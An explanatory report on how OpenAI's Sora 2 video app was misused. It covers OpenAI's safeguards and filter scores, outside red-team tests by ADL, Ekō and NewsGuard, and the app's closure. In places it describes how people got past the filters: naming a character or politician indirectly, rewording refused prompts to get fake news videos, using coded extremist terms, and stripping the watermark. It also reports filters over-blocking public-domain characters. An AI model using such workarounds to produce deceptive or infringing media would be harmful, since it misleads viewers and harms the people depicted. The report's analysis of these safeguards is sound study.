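# 404 Media's reporting on the misuse of OpenAI's Sora 2 video app

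## What Sora 2 was and what OpenAI promised

Sora 2 was OpenAI's second video generator. It turned a written prompt into a clip of a few seconds, with speech and sound. OpenAI released it on 30 September 2025 together with the Sora app, a social app where people made clips and scrolled through other people's. Users filled the feed with copyrighted cartoon characters and dead celebrities. Sora videos also turned up on Facebook, TikTok and X, some of them violent and some passing for real footage. The news site 404 Media covered this misuse from the app's first days until OpenAI shut it down, less than seven months after its release.

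### 404 Media and its Sora articles

404 Media is an independent, journalist-owned company that covers technology. The reporters Jason Koebler, Emanuel Maiberg, Samantha Cole and Joseph Cox founded it. Its writers often use the first person and state their opinions openly. Most of the Sora articles use the word "slop", a dismissive term for cheap AI-generated content, often in the same paragraph as a careful observation, so readers have to separate the opinion from the observation.

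The main articles, roughly in order, are these:

- About 1 October 2025: *People Are Farming and Selling Sora 2 Invite Codes on eBay*, on the resale of invitations to the app.
- About 1 October 2025: *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Copyright Infringement Machine Features Nazi SpongeBobs and Criminal Pikachus*, a first look at the feed.
- 7 October 2025: *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*, on websites that strip the Sora logo from a video.
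- 8 October 2025: *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*, on users' anger at new copyright filters.
- After mid-October 2025: *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled*, on accounts on X and TikTok that posted such clips.
- After mid-October 2025: *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem*, a test of the copyright filters.
- 12 November 2025, by Jason Koebler: *AI-Generated Sora Videos of ICE Raids Are Wildly Viral on Facebook*, on fake footage of US immigration arrests.
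- Late March 2026, probably also by Koebler: *Disney's Sora Disaster Shows AI Will Not Revolutionize Hollywood*, on the closure and the end of a licensing deal with Disney.

404 Media lists only six of these eight articles under its "Sora" tag. The two missing articles, on watermark removers and immigration raids, are the most relevant to whether a Sora video could fool someone.

### How the app worked

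Sora 2 generated video clips from typed descriptions. Clips lasted 10 seconds at launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). By early 2026, users could choose 10 or 15 seconds, according to Euronews (2026). Users could also start from a photo, provided it had no people in it.

OpenAI was proudest of Sora 2's physics. Its launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), gives the example of a basketball player who misses a shot. Older video models might teleport the ball into the hoop because the prompt asked for a basket, but in Sora 2 the ball bounced off the backboard. OpenAI presented this as a step towards simulating the real world. The more realistic physics also made fakes more convincing, since impossible movement is one sign that a video is AI-generated.

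Users chose whether to publish a finished video to the feed. Other people could then comment on it or "remix" it by changing the prompt or putting themselves into the scene. By default, the feed favoured people the user already followed or interacted with, and videos the recommendation system predicted would inspire the user to make something. Users could also tell the system in plain language what they wanted to see. OpenAI wrote that it was "not optimizing for time spent in feed". Its only plan for earning money from the app was to let people pay for an extra video when demand exceeded the available computing power.

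The app opened on iPhones in the United States and Canada, by invitation. OpenAI listed the limited invitations among its precautions in the system card, the document in which it describes a model's risks and safeguards. But people were soon selling the invitations online. A 404 Media reporter bought a code on eBay for $12 and received four new ones on activating the account. A seller could use one of those to open another account, sell the other three and repeat the process. The reporter counted about 20 active listings and 30 completed sales. The invitations may have spread out the load on OpenAI's servers, but they did little to control who joined.

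The app's main feature was the cameo, which let people put their own face and voice into videos. (OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters" and edited its September 2025 launch posts to match.) To make a cameo, the user recorded a short video. According to 404 Media, they said three numbers, then looked at the camera, left, right, up and down. The recording gave the model a likeness to copy. It also served as an identity check, because anyone who wanted to enrol a stranger would have needed footage of that stranger going through the same routine.

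After that, the owner of the cameo decided who could use it and could withdraw permission at any time. The owner could see every video that included the cameo, including other people's unpublished drafts, and could delete any of them. Owners could also set preferences for how their likeness behaved. OpenAI's example was a cameo that always wore a fedora. Soon after launch, Bill Peebles, who ran Sora at OpenAI, told users they could also write restrictions, such as "don’t put me in videos that involve political commentary", which Creative Bloq quoted.

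In principle, this was strong control, more than most people have over photographs of themselves. But it worked only inside Sora, so deleting a video there did not remove copies that someone had already downloaded and posted on another platform.

### The safeguards, in the order a video met them

On launch day, OpenAI described its protections in a short public statement, *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), and a more technical document, the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). Together they give a fairly complete account of what was supposed to happen between a user requesting a video and a stranger seeing it.

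OpenAI's first filter checked the user's request. It used classifiers, which are models that sort content into categories such as allowed and forbidden, to scan the text of the prompt and any uploaded image. If they flagged a violation, Sora 2 made no video. At launch, OpenAI also barred users from uploading videos as source material or photos that showed a realistic person.

A harmlessly worded prompt can still produce a forbidden video, so OpenAI checked the videos as well as the prompts. Safety models examined each clip's frames, a transcript of its speech and a written description of the scene. These models included classifiers for child sexual abuse material and what OpenAI called a "safety-focused reasoning monitor", which it had specially trained to apply its content policies to both pictures and text. If the classifiers or the monitor found a violation, the user did not receive the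 video. In OpenAI's own tests, the checks on finished videos caught at least 95 per cent of unsafe material in every category.

The audio check scanned transcripts, which record only words, so it could not detect the imitation of someone's voice. OpenAI had a separate block on music that imitated living artists or existing works, and conceded in the launch statement that with audio "perfect protections are difficult".

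OpenAI applied stricter rules to the feed, which made sense for an app with users under 18. It scanned everything there, filtered out whatever it judged unsafe or unsuitable for teenagers, and had human reviewers concentrate on the most serious harms. But these rules covered only what people published inside Sora. Users could post clips to TikTok or Facebook without putting them in the feed first, so the rules didn't protect people on those platforms.

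OpenAI relied on marking and tracing for videos that left the app. The most obvious mark was the visible watermark, a small cloud logo with cartoon eyes that moved around the picture. In September 2025, OpenAI stated that "all outputs carry a visible watermark" at launch. The following March, OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) used "many" instead of "all". Websites that removed the logo appeared within a week of the launch.

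Each file also carried C2PA metadata, a signed record of where the file came from, in a format that several companies share. Viewers do not see this record, so it helps them only if it is still attached when the video reaches a platform, and the platform reads it and tells them what it shows.

As a last resort, OpenAI had internal search tools that could match images or audio against Sora's output. These did not depend on any mark in the file, so in principle they could identify a video after someone had removed both the logo and the metadata. OpenAI claimed the tools could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy" but gave no figure. People outside the company, such as journalists, could not run the search themselves and would have had to ask OpenAI.

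### What the launch rules forbade

Under OpenAI's rules, Sora 2 was not to generate living public figures from a text prompt, or any other real person, unless that person had made a cameo and given permission. OpenAI made an exception for dead public figures, which it called "historical figures", as Fortune (2025) reported in the week after launch. At first, it also allowed copyrighted characters unless their owners objected.

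The rules on minors were the most detailed. OpenAI barred children under 13 from all its products. It applied stricter content filters to users it believed to be under 18, and tightened those filters further when an uploaded image or a cameo seemed to show a child. Adults could not start a conversation with a teenager in the app, and the app did not recommend teenagers' profiles to adults. The app limited teenagers' continuous scrolling by default, but parents could override the limit through ChatGPT's parental controls. The rules banned users of any age from using Sora to exploit, endanger or sexualise minors.

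What OpenAI promised about violence is less clear. The usage policies that OpenAI summarised in the system card banned content that threatened or harassed people, or that was "intended to incite violence or the suffering of others". Taken alone, the quoted wording depends on the maker's intent, which a filter cannot detect. In practice, OpenAI also treated "violence and gore" as a separate category, had outside testers try to produce it, and scanned finished videos for it. It ran extra checks for graphic violence and nudity on videos that featured a real person's likeness.

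OpenAI's policies also prohibited misleading others through impersonation, scams or fraud. But whether a video deceives anybody depends mostly on where it appears and what the caption claims. A clip of a police officer leading a man onto a bus breaks no rule as obvious fiction, but it may be disinformation on a Facebook page that presents it as news. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that some deceptive content is "not easily detectable by classifiers", and it relied on the watermark, the metadata and the search tools to reduce the risk. Because filters did less to prevent deception than other kinds of misuse, a user who removed the watermark and metadata removed a large part of the protection.

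To enforce all this, OpenAI used automatic detection, human review and a button for reporting videos, and it could penalise users or take their content down. The company warned at the end of the system card that some violations "may still circumvent mitigations".

### The end of Sora

OpenAI published an updated account of Sora's safeguards on 23 March 2026. Users could now animate photos of real people if they attested that those people had consented, which the launch rules had prohibited. The next day, OpenAI announced that it was shutting Sora down. "What you made with Sora mattered," the company wrote in a farewell message that AP (2026) quoted.

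According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website closed on 26 April 2026. The API, which let outside developers build Sora 2 into their own software, was scheduled to close on 24 September, and did. Users could export their videos, after which OpenAI planned to delete their data permanently. Nobody outside the company can now sample the feed, so the only material available is what people saved or reposted and what reporters wrote at the time.

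OpenAI attributed the closure to demand for computing power. In a statement to The Verge, reproduced by the human rights organisation BHRRC, spokesperson Kayla Wood said that "As we focus and compute demand grows", the Sora researchers would concentrate on simulating the physical world for robotics. Her statement did not mention misuse. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) described Sora as consuming significant computing power when every leading AI company was short of it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted the capacity for coding tools and business customers.

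404 Media instead took the closure as proof that people did not want AI-generated entertainment. The download figures offer some support for this. The app had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT did, but by January downloads had fallen 45 per cent, according to TechCrunch figures that Axios cited. Both explanations could be true, since an expensive app is easier to cut when its audience is shrinking. (The same 404 Media article gave Sora a "four-month existence", but nearly six months passed between the launch and the announcement of the closure.) The closure also ended an agreement under which Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters for use in Sora. A source told Axios that no money had changed hands.

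Sora may yet come back in another form. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported talks between OpenAI and a startup that makes AI video tools for filmmakers. Its founders are the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa and Bill Peebles, who had run Sora. The startup would adapt Sora and sell it as professional software or services, and OpenAI would receive a stake in the startup, according to a Chinese summary of the story, 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026). The two sides had not settled whether the startup would get the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. This matters for safety because most of the protections OpenAI announced in 2025 were separate systems that ran before and after the model, so a company that received only the weights would have to supply its own.

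## What reporters saw in the app, and how OpenAI changed its rules

### The feed on the first day

A 404 Media reporter scrolling through the new Sora app soon saw a video of Pikachu, the Pokémon mascot, stealing Poké Balls from a CVS pharmacy. Next came SpongeBob SquarePants as Hitler, giving a speech about the "scourge of fish ruining Bikini Bottom", and then the title screen of a made-up Nintendo game. 404 Media also listed a fake scene from *The Simpsons*, Rick and Morty inside several video games, and another Pokémon signing the Declaration of Independence.

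404 Media simply looked through the app, which was enough to show that such videos existed and that a new user could find them without trying. Other journalists saw similar videos. NPR came across a fascist SpongeBob, and Ronald McDonald fleeing the police in a hamburger car. TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood's Uneasy Alliance With AI* described a popular early format, fake police bodycam footage in which SpongeBob swears at a traffic stop and speeds off.

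404 Media went further in its subheading, writing that videos of copyrighted characters appeared to be Sora's main use. The reporter couldn't establish that by scrolling, because a recommendation system selected the videos, the reporter kept no count, and the feed held only what people had decided to publish. A few days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Sora update #1* that "a lot of videos are being generated for very small audiences", so much of what people made probably never reached a stranger's feed.

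Launch week was also an unusual time to look. As the 404 Media reporter acknowledged, journalists and users test the limits of every new tool when it comes out, which would have filled the early feed with provocations. By November, Fortune (2025) was describing the typical Sora video on other platforms as something like Queen Elizabeth II rapping, or fake doorbell footage of a boa constrictor on the porch. (That is an impression too, with no count behind it.)

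404 Media's more serious charge was about copyright. The reporter wrote that OpenAI had "completely given up any pretense" that Sora was anything other than a machine trained on other people's unpaid work and able to recreate it. The reporter recalled that Nintendo and the Pokémon Company had sued a fan over an unofficial Pokémon party with free entry, and demanded $5,400. The videos in the feed are direct evidence that Sora 2 could recreate the characters, but nobody could tell from watching them what OpenAI had trained it on or whether anyone got paid.

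OpenAI told NPR that it knew copyrighted characters were appearing in the app and felt that allowing them gave users more freedom. Varun Shetty, its head of media partnerships, said people were eager to engage with the "stories, characters, and worlds they love", and that OpenAI would block characters when their owners asked. This reply supports part of 404 Media's charge, since it shows that Pikachu was in the feed at launch under OpenAI's policy and not through a filter failure.

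### From opt-out to opt-in

The launch policy was opt-out, so users could generate a character until its owner objected. OpenAI told studios and other owners about this a few days before the release, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by TheWrap. Owners could object through a form, but they couldn't use it to protect everything they owned at once. They had to name specific characters or flag particular videos, as *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025), from a Harvard law journal, explains. This meant a great deal of paperwork for a large studio.

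In a letter that TheWrap quoted, Disney told OpenAI to keep all Disney works out of Sora and said that it was "not required to 'opt out'" to keep its legal rights. Steven Stein, an entertainment lawyer, told TheWrap that AI companies would rather beg for forgiveness than ask for permission.

OpenAI blocked some characters from the start. *I've fallen into Sora's slippery slop* describes two prompts tried in launch week, one for a princess who looked like Elsa from *Frozen* and one for a superhero dressed like Spider-Man. The app flagged both, although Rick and Morty had appeared in the reporter's feed.

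Altman announced a change of policy on Friday 3 October (the date is from Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI to boost content owners’ control for Sora AI video app*, 2025). In *Sora update #1*, he promised owners more detailed control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness but with additional controls", referring to the cameo system. Owners could specify how people used a character, "including not at all". Altman also planned to share revenue with owners who allowed their characters to be used, though he hadn't worked out how. He warned that some videos would get through that shouldn't.

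Altman presented all this as a response to demand, writing that many rights owners were "very excited" about a new kind of "interactive fan fiction" and wanted a say in how it worked. But the following Monday, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, called on OpenAI to take "immediate and decisive action" against infringement.

404 Media later described the new policy as blocking every character until its owner agreed, though the post does not explicitly promise this. OpenAI began adding blocks that same Friday, according to TheWrap, so for users the default had changed.

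The public record doesn't show how much the press coverage and the studios' complaints each contributed to the change. 404 Media wrote that OpenAI had been criticized by "journalists like ourselves" and also, "it seems", by rightsholders. The Verge linked the reversal to public outcry and the Nazi SpongeBob videos. Altman credited feedback from users, rightsholders and "other interested groups". 404 Media's report on the feed came out about two days before Altman's post, so it may well have helped, but the studios had known about the policy since before the launch.

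### Filters that blocked Dracula

Eight days after the launch, 404 Media reported that the new filters were blocking too much. The reporter asked for Dracula hanging out in Paris, and the app replied that the content might violate its rules on "similarity to third-party content". It also rejected Winnie the Pooh and Steamboat Willie, the 1928 version of Mickey Mouse. All three characters are in the public domain in the United States, meaning their original copyrights have expired and anyone may use them.

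Mickey and Pooh are hard for a filter to judge, because Disney still owns later versions of both and a short prompt may not make clear which version the user wants. The mistake with Dracula, who comes from an 1897 novel, is harder to explain. These few prompts show that the filters made this kind of mistake with some very famous characters, but not how often they made it.

Gizmodo, citing 404 Media, described Twitter and Reddit as flooded with users' complaints about the blocks. Some users protested inside the app, and TheWrap saw one video in which Martin Luther King Jr. called for an end to the blocks.

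The filters also missed characters that OpenAI presumably wanted to block. After the new rules took effect, TheWrap's reporter quickly made a video with Godzilla dancing in the background and another of a flight through a Death Star-like trench, pursued by TIE fighters. 404 Media later found more gaps in its own tests.

Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* compared Sora to early YouTube, which was full of infringing clips until a lawsuit pushed it to fingerprint every upload. That suggests the problem was fixable, but OpenAI's version was harder because fingerprinting matches an upload against a known original, and a new Sora video of Godzilla has none. A filter has to judge whether the video looks too much like Godzilla, and a filter strict enough to catch most lookalikes will probably also catch some innocent videos.

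### Dead public figures

404 Media covered Sora videos of dead people only in articles mainly about other subjects. Its first-day report mentions Michael Jackson dancing in a room that seemed "vaguely Russian". In a later article on the copyright filters, the reporter says that in 30 seconds of scrolling they came across many videos of Tupac Shakur, Kobe Bryant, Juice Wrld and DMX rapping, which had become a running joke on the app. Other outlets, including the Washington Post, NPR and the news agency AFP, reported on such videos more fully.

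Users could make videos of dead celebrities because OpenAI exempted "historical figures" from its ban on depicting public figures without consent. *Sora videos of deceased celebrities spark backlash* (Nusca, 2025) mentions some that were just silly, such as Tupac living in Cuba and the naturalist Steve Irwin stabbing the stingray that killed him. Others were degrading. Nusca quotes the Washington Post, which found clips of Malcolm X making crude jokes and talking about defecating on himself. AFP's *AI resurrections of dead celebrities amuse and rankle* (2025) describes videos in which Martin Luther King Jr. made monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech.

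NPR's reporters tried the app and easily made a video of President Richard Nixon telling the nation on television that the moon landing was fake. That video could pass for archive footage, unlike one of Malcolm X wrestling, which hardly anyone would mistake for a real recording.

Families of dead celebrities had no equivalent of the cameo controls that protected living people. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people on Instagram to stop sending her videos of her father, and compared them to "over-processed hotdogs" made from people's lives. The family of the children's television host Fred Rogers was "frustrated" by the videos of him, according to a statement that ArcaMax carried. One showed him holding a gun. ArcaMax also reported that Sora clips of other dead celebrities had drawn millions of views on social media.

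By 8 October, OpenAI was letting the estates of "recently deceased" public figures ask it to block their likeness, but it did not define "recently", as Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) noted. On 16 October, OpenAI and the King estate announced that OpenAI had paused videos of King at the estate's request while it strengthened its "guardrails for historical figures". *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* (Graves, 2025) reproduces part of their joint statement.

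King died in 1968, so the pause went well beyond the "recently deceased". The joint statement also left out "recently" and invited estates to make requests. Yet in December an OpenAI spokesman once again told AFP that the option was for "recently deceased" figures. The estate of someone famous who had died decades earlier could not have known from these statements whether OpenAI had to honour its request. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, also found it unclear how OpenAI would decide who counted as a public or historical figure.

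The policy was an opt-out, the arrangement Disney had rejected for its cartoons. By mid-October, the cartoon character SpongeBob had more protection by default than Malcolm X. In *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a University of Miami law review article, Rosenberg objects that the policy left estates to search the internet for abuses and request removals. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the company GetReal Security, told AFP that OpenAI had "(mostly)" stopped the King videos but was doing nothing for many other celebrities. He also expected other AI models to lack even these safeguards.

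### Free speech and the rights of heirs

OpenAI said it made the exception because of "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures". This is a better argument than the videos made it look. Novelists, satirists and film-makers often portray the dead in ways their families dislike. If heirs could veto any portrayal, some would block accurate but unflattering ones.

US law gives the argument some support, as Munshi explains in *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025). In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. The law professor Marc Blitz argued in 2020 that this reasoning presumptively covers deepfakes, although he thought the government could still regulate some of them. Courts allow restrictions on some kinds of speech, including obscenity, fraud and defamation. Defamation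 law is little use to these families, though, because in the US it generally does not protect the dead.

It is easy to sympathise with King's family, but Graves worried that a company that removes videos after a complaint might do the same for a president who can threaten its data centres. Some image generators might then allow mockery of only one party, and others might block all depictions of real people.

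However, the First Amendment limits the government, and OpenAI is a private company. As Munshi points out, it was probably free to set whatever rules it liked. OpenAI therefore had to decide what a good policy would be, and a company can value satire without agreeing to generate every insult a user requests.

Bernice King, a lawyer and King's daughter, wrote that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech. They were foolishness." This is weak as a statement of constitutional law, since the First Amendment protects much foolish speech. Her other argument, reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez, is stronger. She said her father's image was not in the public domain, and many states let heirs control a dead person's likeness.

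The right of publicity mainly restricts the commercial use of someone's name or likeness, and it varies considerably by state. NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* reports that heirs in California hold the right for 70 years after a celebrity's death. Bernice King cited periods of up to 100 years elsewhere, and Rosenberg notes that some states have no such right. These laws would be fairly simple to apply to an advertiser who used Martin Luther King Jr.'s face without permission, but they are harder to apply to a joke that an unpaid user made on a company's app.

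### The agreement with Hollywood

OpenAI's rules already required living performers' consent, so they should not have needed a new agreement. But users generated videos of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, without his consent. Cranston took the matter to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. By then, two of the biggest talent agencies, Creative Artists Agency and United Talent Agency, had opted their clients out of Sora, and United Talent had called the app "exploitation, not innovation".

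On 20 October, OpenAI published a joint statement with Cranston, the union, both agencies and the agencies' trade association. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reported that OpenAI apologised for the videos of Cranston and promised to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI also committed to answering complaints "expeditiously".

OpenAI had announced at launch that people would have to opt in before Sora could use their voices and likenesses, but it failed to enforce that rule in Cranston's case. NPR's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* presented the rule as a new policy. The agreement gave performers a public commitment to enforce it and OpenAI's support for the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law against unauthorised digital replicas of people. Sean Astin, the union's president, said that performers needed such a law. The agreement did not end the exception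 for the dead, and Rosenberg, writing after Cranston's complaint, noted that OpenAI still allowed videos of dead celebrities.

### The Disney deal

In October, Disney demanded that OpenAI keep its characters out of Sora. On 11 December, it agreed to license more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars to OpenAI for three years. The agreement excluded actors' faces and voices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney Licenses Characters to OpenAI, Takes $1 Billion Stake* (2025). A user could have put Woody from *Toy Story* in a video, for example, but the licence gave no right to Tom Hanks's voice. Disney also planned to show a selection of the videos on Disney+, according to its announcement.

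Altman had described this sort of arrangement in October, with owners allowing the use of their characters on terms they set. The companies expected the first videos in early 2026, but OpenAI announced in March that it was closing Sora, before Disney fans had been able to make any.

Under a headline about AI failing to revolutionise Hollywood, 404 Media concluded that when a company serves slop to paying customers, "no one wants it". But Disney+ subscribers never had the chance to reject the videos. The article also describes Disney as "pulling the plug", but OpenAI closed Sora, and the two companies then wound down their partnership, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported.

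The reported reasons for the closure have more to do with money and computing power. OpenAI shifted towards coding and business customers ahead of a possible stock market listing, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026). In *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, Field (2026) wrote that Sora seemed to have used a massive amount of computing power without earning enough to justify it, and that industry sources thought it lagged behind rival video models. The Information noted that xAI and Google continued working on AI video after OpenAI stopped, which suggests they still saw some demand for it.

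Weak demand may still have played a part, since Sora's downloads had fallen sharply by January. But low revenue doesn't necessarily mean low interest, and an app like Sora can lose money because people use it a lot, at least while the novelty lasts. In his October post, Altman wrote that people were each making far more videos than OpenAI had expected, and that the company would "have to somehow make money" from them.

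Disney kept looking for short videos made by fans. In August 2026 it agreed to let TikTok creators use existing footage from hundreds of its films and television shows, starting with a trial in the United States. The videos will also appear on Disney+, according to 超聚焦's *奥特曼没实现的迪士尼梦，被张一鸣做了* (2026), a Chinese business column.

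## Tests of the filters and the watermark

### OpenAI's own scores

Before releasing Sora 2, OpenAI tested its filters on thousands of adversarial prompts, which are written to make a system break its own rules. It first ran the prompts through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which tried to carry out every request. This produced both harmful and harmless videos. It then measured how well the product's real filters told them apart, using the frames, captions and audio transcripts.

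For each category, OpenAI reported the share of unsafe videos that the filters blocked and the share of harmless videos that they let through. Neither figure means much alone, since a filter that blocked everything would score 100 per cent on unsafe videos and zero on harmless ones.

| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos let through |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Adult nudity and sexual content showing a person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
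| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Other adult nudity and sexual content | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Political persuasion that broke the rules | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

The filters missed 4.9 per cent of the unsafe videos in the violence category. If every attempt had the same independent chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.951¹⁰ ≈ 0.395). Real attempts aren't independent, so a user who learns from each refusal may do better, and one who keeps repeating a request that the filter recognises will do worse.

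Testers wrote these prompts to cause trouble, and most people weren't asking for gore, so the result doesn't mean that 5 per cent of Sora videos were violent. The scores also cover only the check on finished videos, so they leave out anything the earlier check on prompts would have stopped. On the other hand, OpenAI could test only the tricks it knew about in September 2025.

The score for harmless videos matters more than it may seem. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 videos were violent enough to break the rules. At OpenAI's rates, the filters would miss about five of those and block about 297 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so roughly three-quarters of the blocked videos would be harmless. (This probably overstates the problem, because harmless videos from an adversarial test are likely to be closer to the line than ordinary ones.)

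The table has no row for copyrighted characters, dead public figures or deception, the subjects of much of 404 Media's coverage. The public evidence on those subjects comes from much smaller tests by outsiders.

### Outside tests of the filters

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested a category that OpenAI had scored. For *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*, ADL analysts gave 50 hateful or extremist prompts to four video generators. Sora 2 refused 30, the most of the four. Google's Veo 3 refused ten, a model from the company Hedra two, and the original Sora none.

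Sora 2's 60 per cent is still well below the 96.82 per cent that OpenAI reported for extremism and hate. Part of the gap may come from ADL's prompts, which included coded terms that extremists use to get past moderators. OpenAI's score also depends on which videos its graders labelled unsafe. If a grader didn't recognise a coded reference, the video would have counted as harmless, and letting it through would have counted as correct.

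The campaign group Ekō tested accounts registered to teenagers, which were supposed to have stricter filters. Ekō's *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) reports 22 harmful videos made from these accounts, including school-shooting role-plays and a girl taking drugs. The videos show that the stricter filters could fail, but calculating how often would also require the number of attempts.

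For other researchers, the filters blocked too many requests. *ICAT* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well video models predict physical accidents, reports that 5,266 of 12,538 requests to Sora 2 produced no video, a refusal rate of 42 per cent. The researchers retried and reworded refused requests, so the same scenario could be counted several times, and a video of an accident can easily resemble a violent one. Even so, the rate is far higher than OpenAI's table would suggest, since its lowest score for harmless videos is 94.6 per cent.

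After OpenAI had started blocking characters by default, 404 Media tested the copyright filters and found that requests that avoided a blocked name could still produce the character or, for a living person, a lookalike. The article gives only a few examples, and the reporter had a tip from a user who already knew the workaround. The examples show that the filters could be bypassed, but not how often an ordinary user would have managed it. OpenAI did not respond to the reporter's request for comment.

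*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness in earlier image and video generators, using 50 famous characters as a test. When the prompt included the character's name, the main image model tested produced about 60 per cent of the characters. With a 60-word description and no name, it still produced about 48 per cent. Sometimes two generic words were enough, so a user could get a famous character by accident. A list of banned names would therefore have stopped the most obvious requests but missed many others.

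404 Media described keyword blocking as the simplest and cheapest way to moderate a generator. It implied that Sora relied on something similar, but said it didn't know how OpenAI's system worked. The system card mentions blocklists, but OpenAI also used the classifiers and output checks described earlier, so keywords were at most one part of the system.

This makes the result more embarrassing for OpenAI, because a recognisable cartoon character also had to get past the check on finished videos. That check may not have covered characters. The system card doesn't mention copyrighted characters, and OpenAI wrote it before changing its copyright policy.

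### The argument about training data

According to 404 Media's headline, OpenAI "can't fix" Sora's copyright problem because it built the product with "stolen content". The article argues that Sora could recreate a video game only because its training data included footage of that game. Filters hide this ability without removing it, so users keep finding ways around them. To solve the problem, OpenAI would have to make the model "unlearn" the material by deleting it from the training data and training again. That would be extremely expensive, and 404 Media thought it would probably ruin the model. The reporter added that even if OpenAI blocked every cartoon character, Sora would still use what it had learned from the cartoons to make all its other videos.

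The test supports the first part of this argument. Sora 2 could still recreate characters that OpenAI was trying to block, and the recreations were accurate enough that it had very likely trained on pictures or footage of them. OpenAI describes the training data too vaguely to confirm this, listing public internet material, data from partners, and data from users and OpenAI's own trainers.

A filter test can't show that Sora needed the copyrighted material to work. Showing that would require training a similar model without the material and comparing the two. "Stolen" is a legal and moral judgement, and courts and critics can disagree about it even if they agree on all the facts about the filters. The article's last line, which calls everything Sora made "just other people's stuff", is also a judgement that a filter test can't settle.

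Retraining the model might not solve the problem either. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) agree that retraining a large model is often prohibitively expensive and that filters on its output will always be imperfect. But they also explain that a company could remove every copyrighted image of Spider-Man from the training data and still end up with a model that draws something very like him, because the model generalises from the remaining data. OpenAI would therefore have needed filters even after retraining.

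The article concedes that OpenAI might "get a handle on the problem soon" by banning more phrases and checking more finished videos, which it calls expensive but effective. Researchers used an AI model to recognise characters in generated pictures, and it was right 82.5 per cent of the time, so automatic recognition was feasible in 2024, though far from perfect. The headline is too strong if "fix" means stopping most infringing videos. Better filters would not help, though, if it means paying for the training material or getting permission to use it.

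### False news on request

OpenAI banned deception but published no score for how well its filters prevented it. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, tried to measure this for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. In mid-October 2025, two analysts took 20 false claims that had recently spread online and asked Sora for a video of each. When Sora refused, they reworded the request up to twice. They got videos for 16 of the claims, 11 of them at the first attempt.

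One video showed a Moldovan election official destroying ballots, and another showed a toddler held by US immigration officers. Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts. Five of the 20 claims had come from Russian influence operations, and Sora made videos of all five. It refused four claims, two of them about medicine. Rubinson and Chomnalez couldn't tell why it had blocked those four and allowed the rest.

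The 80 per cent success rate doesn't cover false claims about named public officials. The analysts left out six of these because OpenAI said it blocked depictions of such people. If they had tested all six and Sora had refused them, the rate would have been 16 out of 26, or 62 per cent.

Some of these requests would have been hard for any filter to judge. A video of a company spokesperson announcing the end of a sponsorship contains nothing forbidden, and a filter would have no grounds to block it without information showing that the announcement was false. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix pointed to the rules against misleading people and said the company took action when it detected misuse, but by then the video may already be on another platform.

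On 10 October the analysts also got Sora to make videos of a man resembling Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, without using his name. On 15 and 16 October the same request failed on several accounts, as did similar attempts to get Donald Trump and Elon Musk. OpenAI was apparently repairing its filters within days, at least for some living politicians. A week before, Hany Farid, the Berkeley professor quoted earlier on dead celebrities, had told 404 Media he wanted to know whether OpenAI would "adapt and strengthen" its guardrails, as users were getting around a ban on Hitler by describing him.

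### Removing the watermark

OpenAI could fix a filter on its own servers, but it could not control a video once someone had downloaded it. On 7 October, a week after the launch, 404 Media reported that about half a dozen websites offered to remove the Sora watermark. It tried three, and all worked within seconds. Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) reported that tutorials had appeared on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok within the same week.

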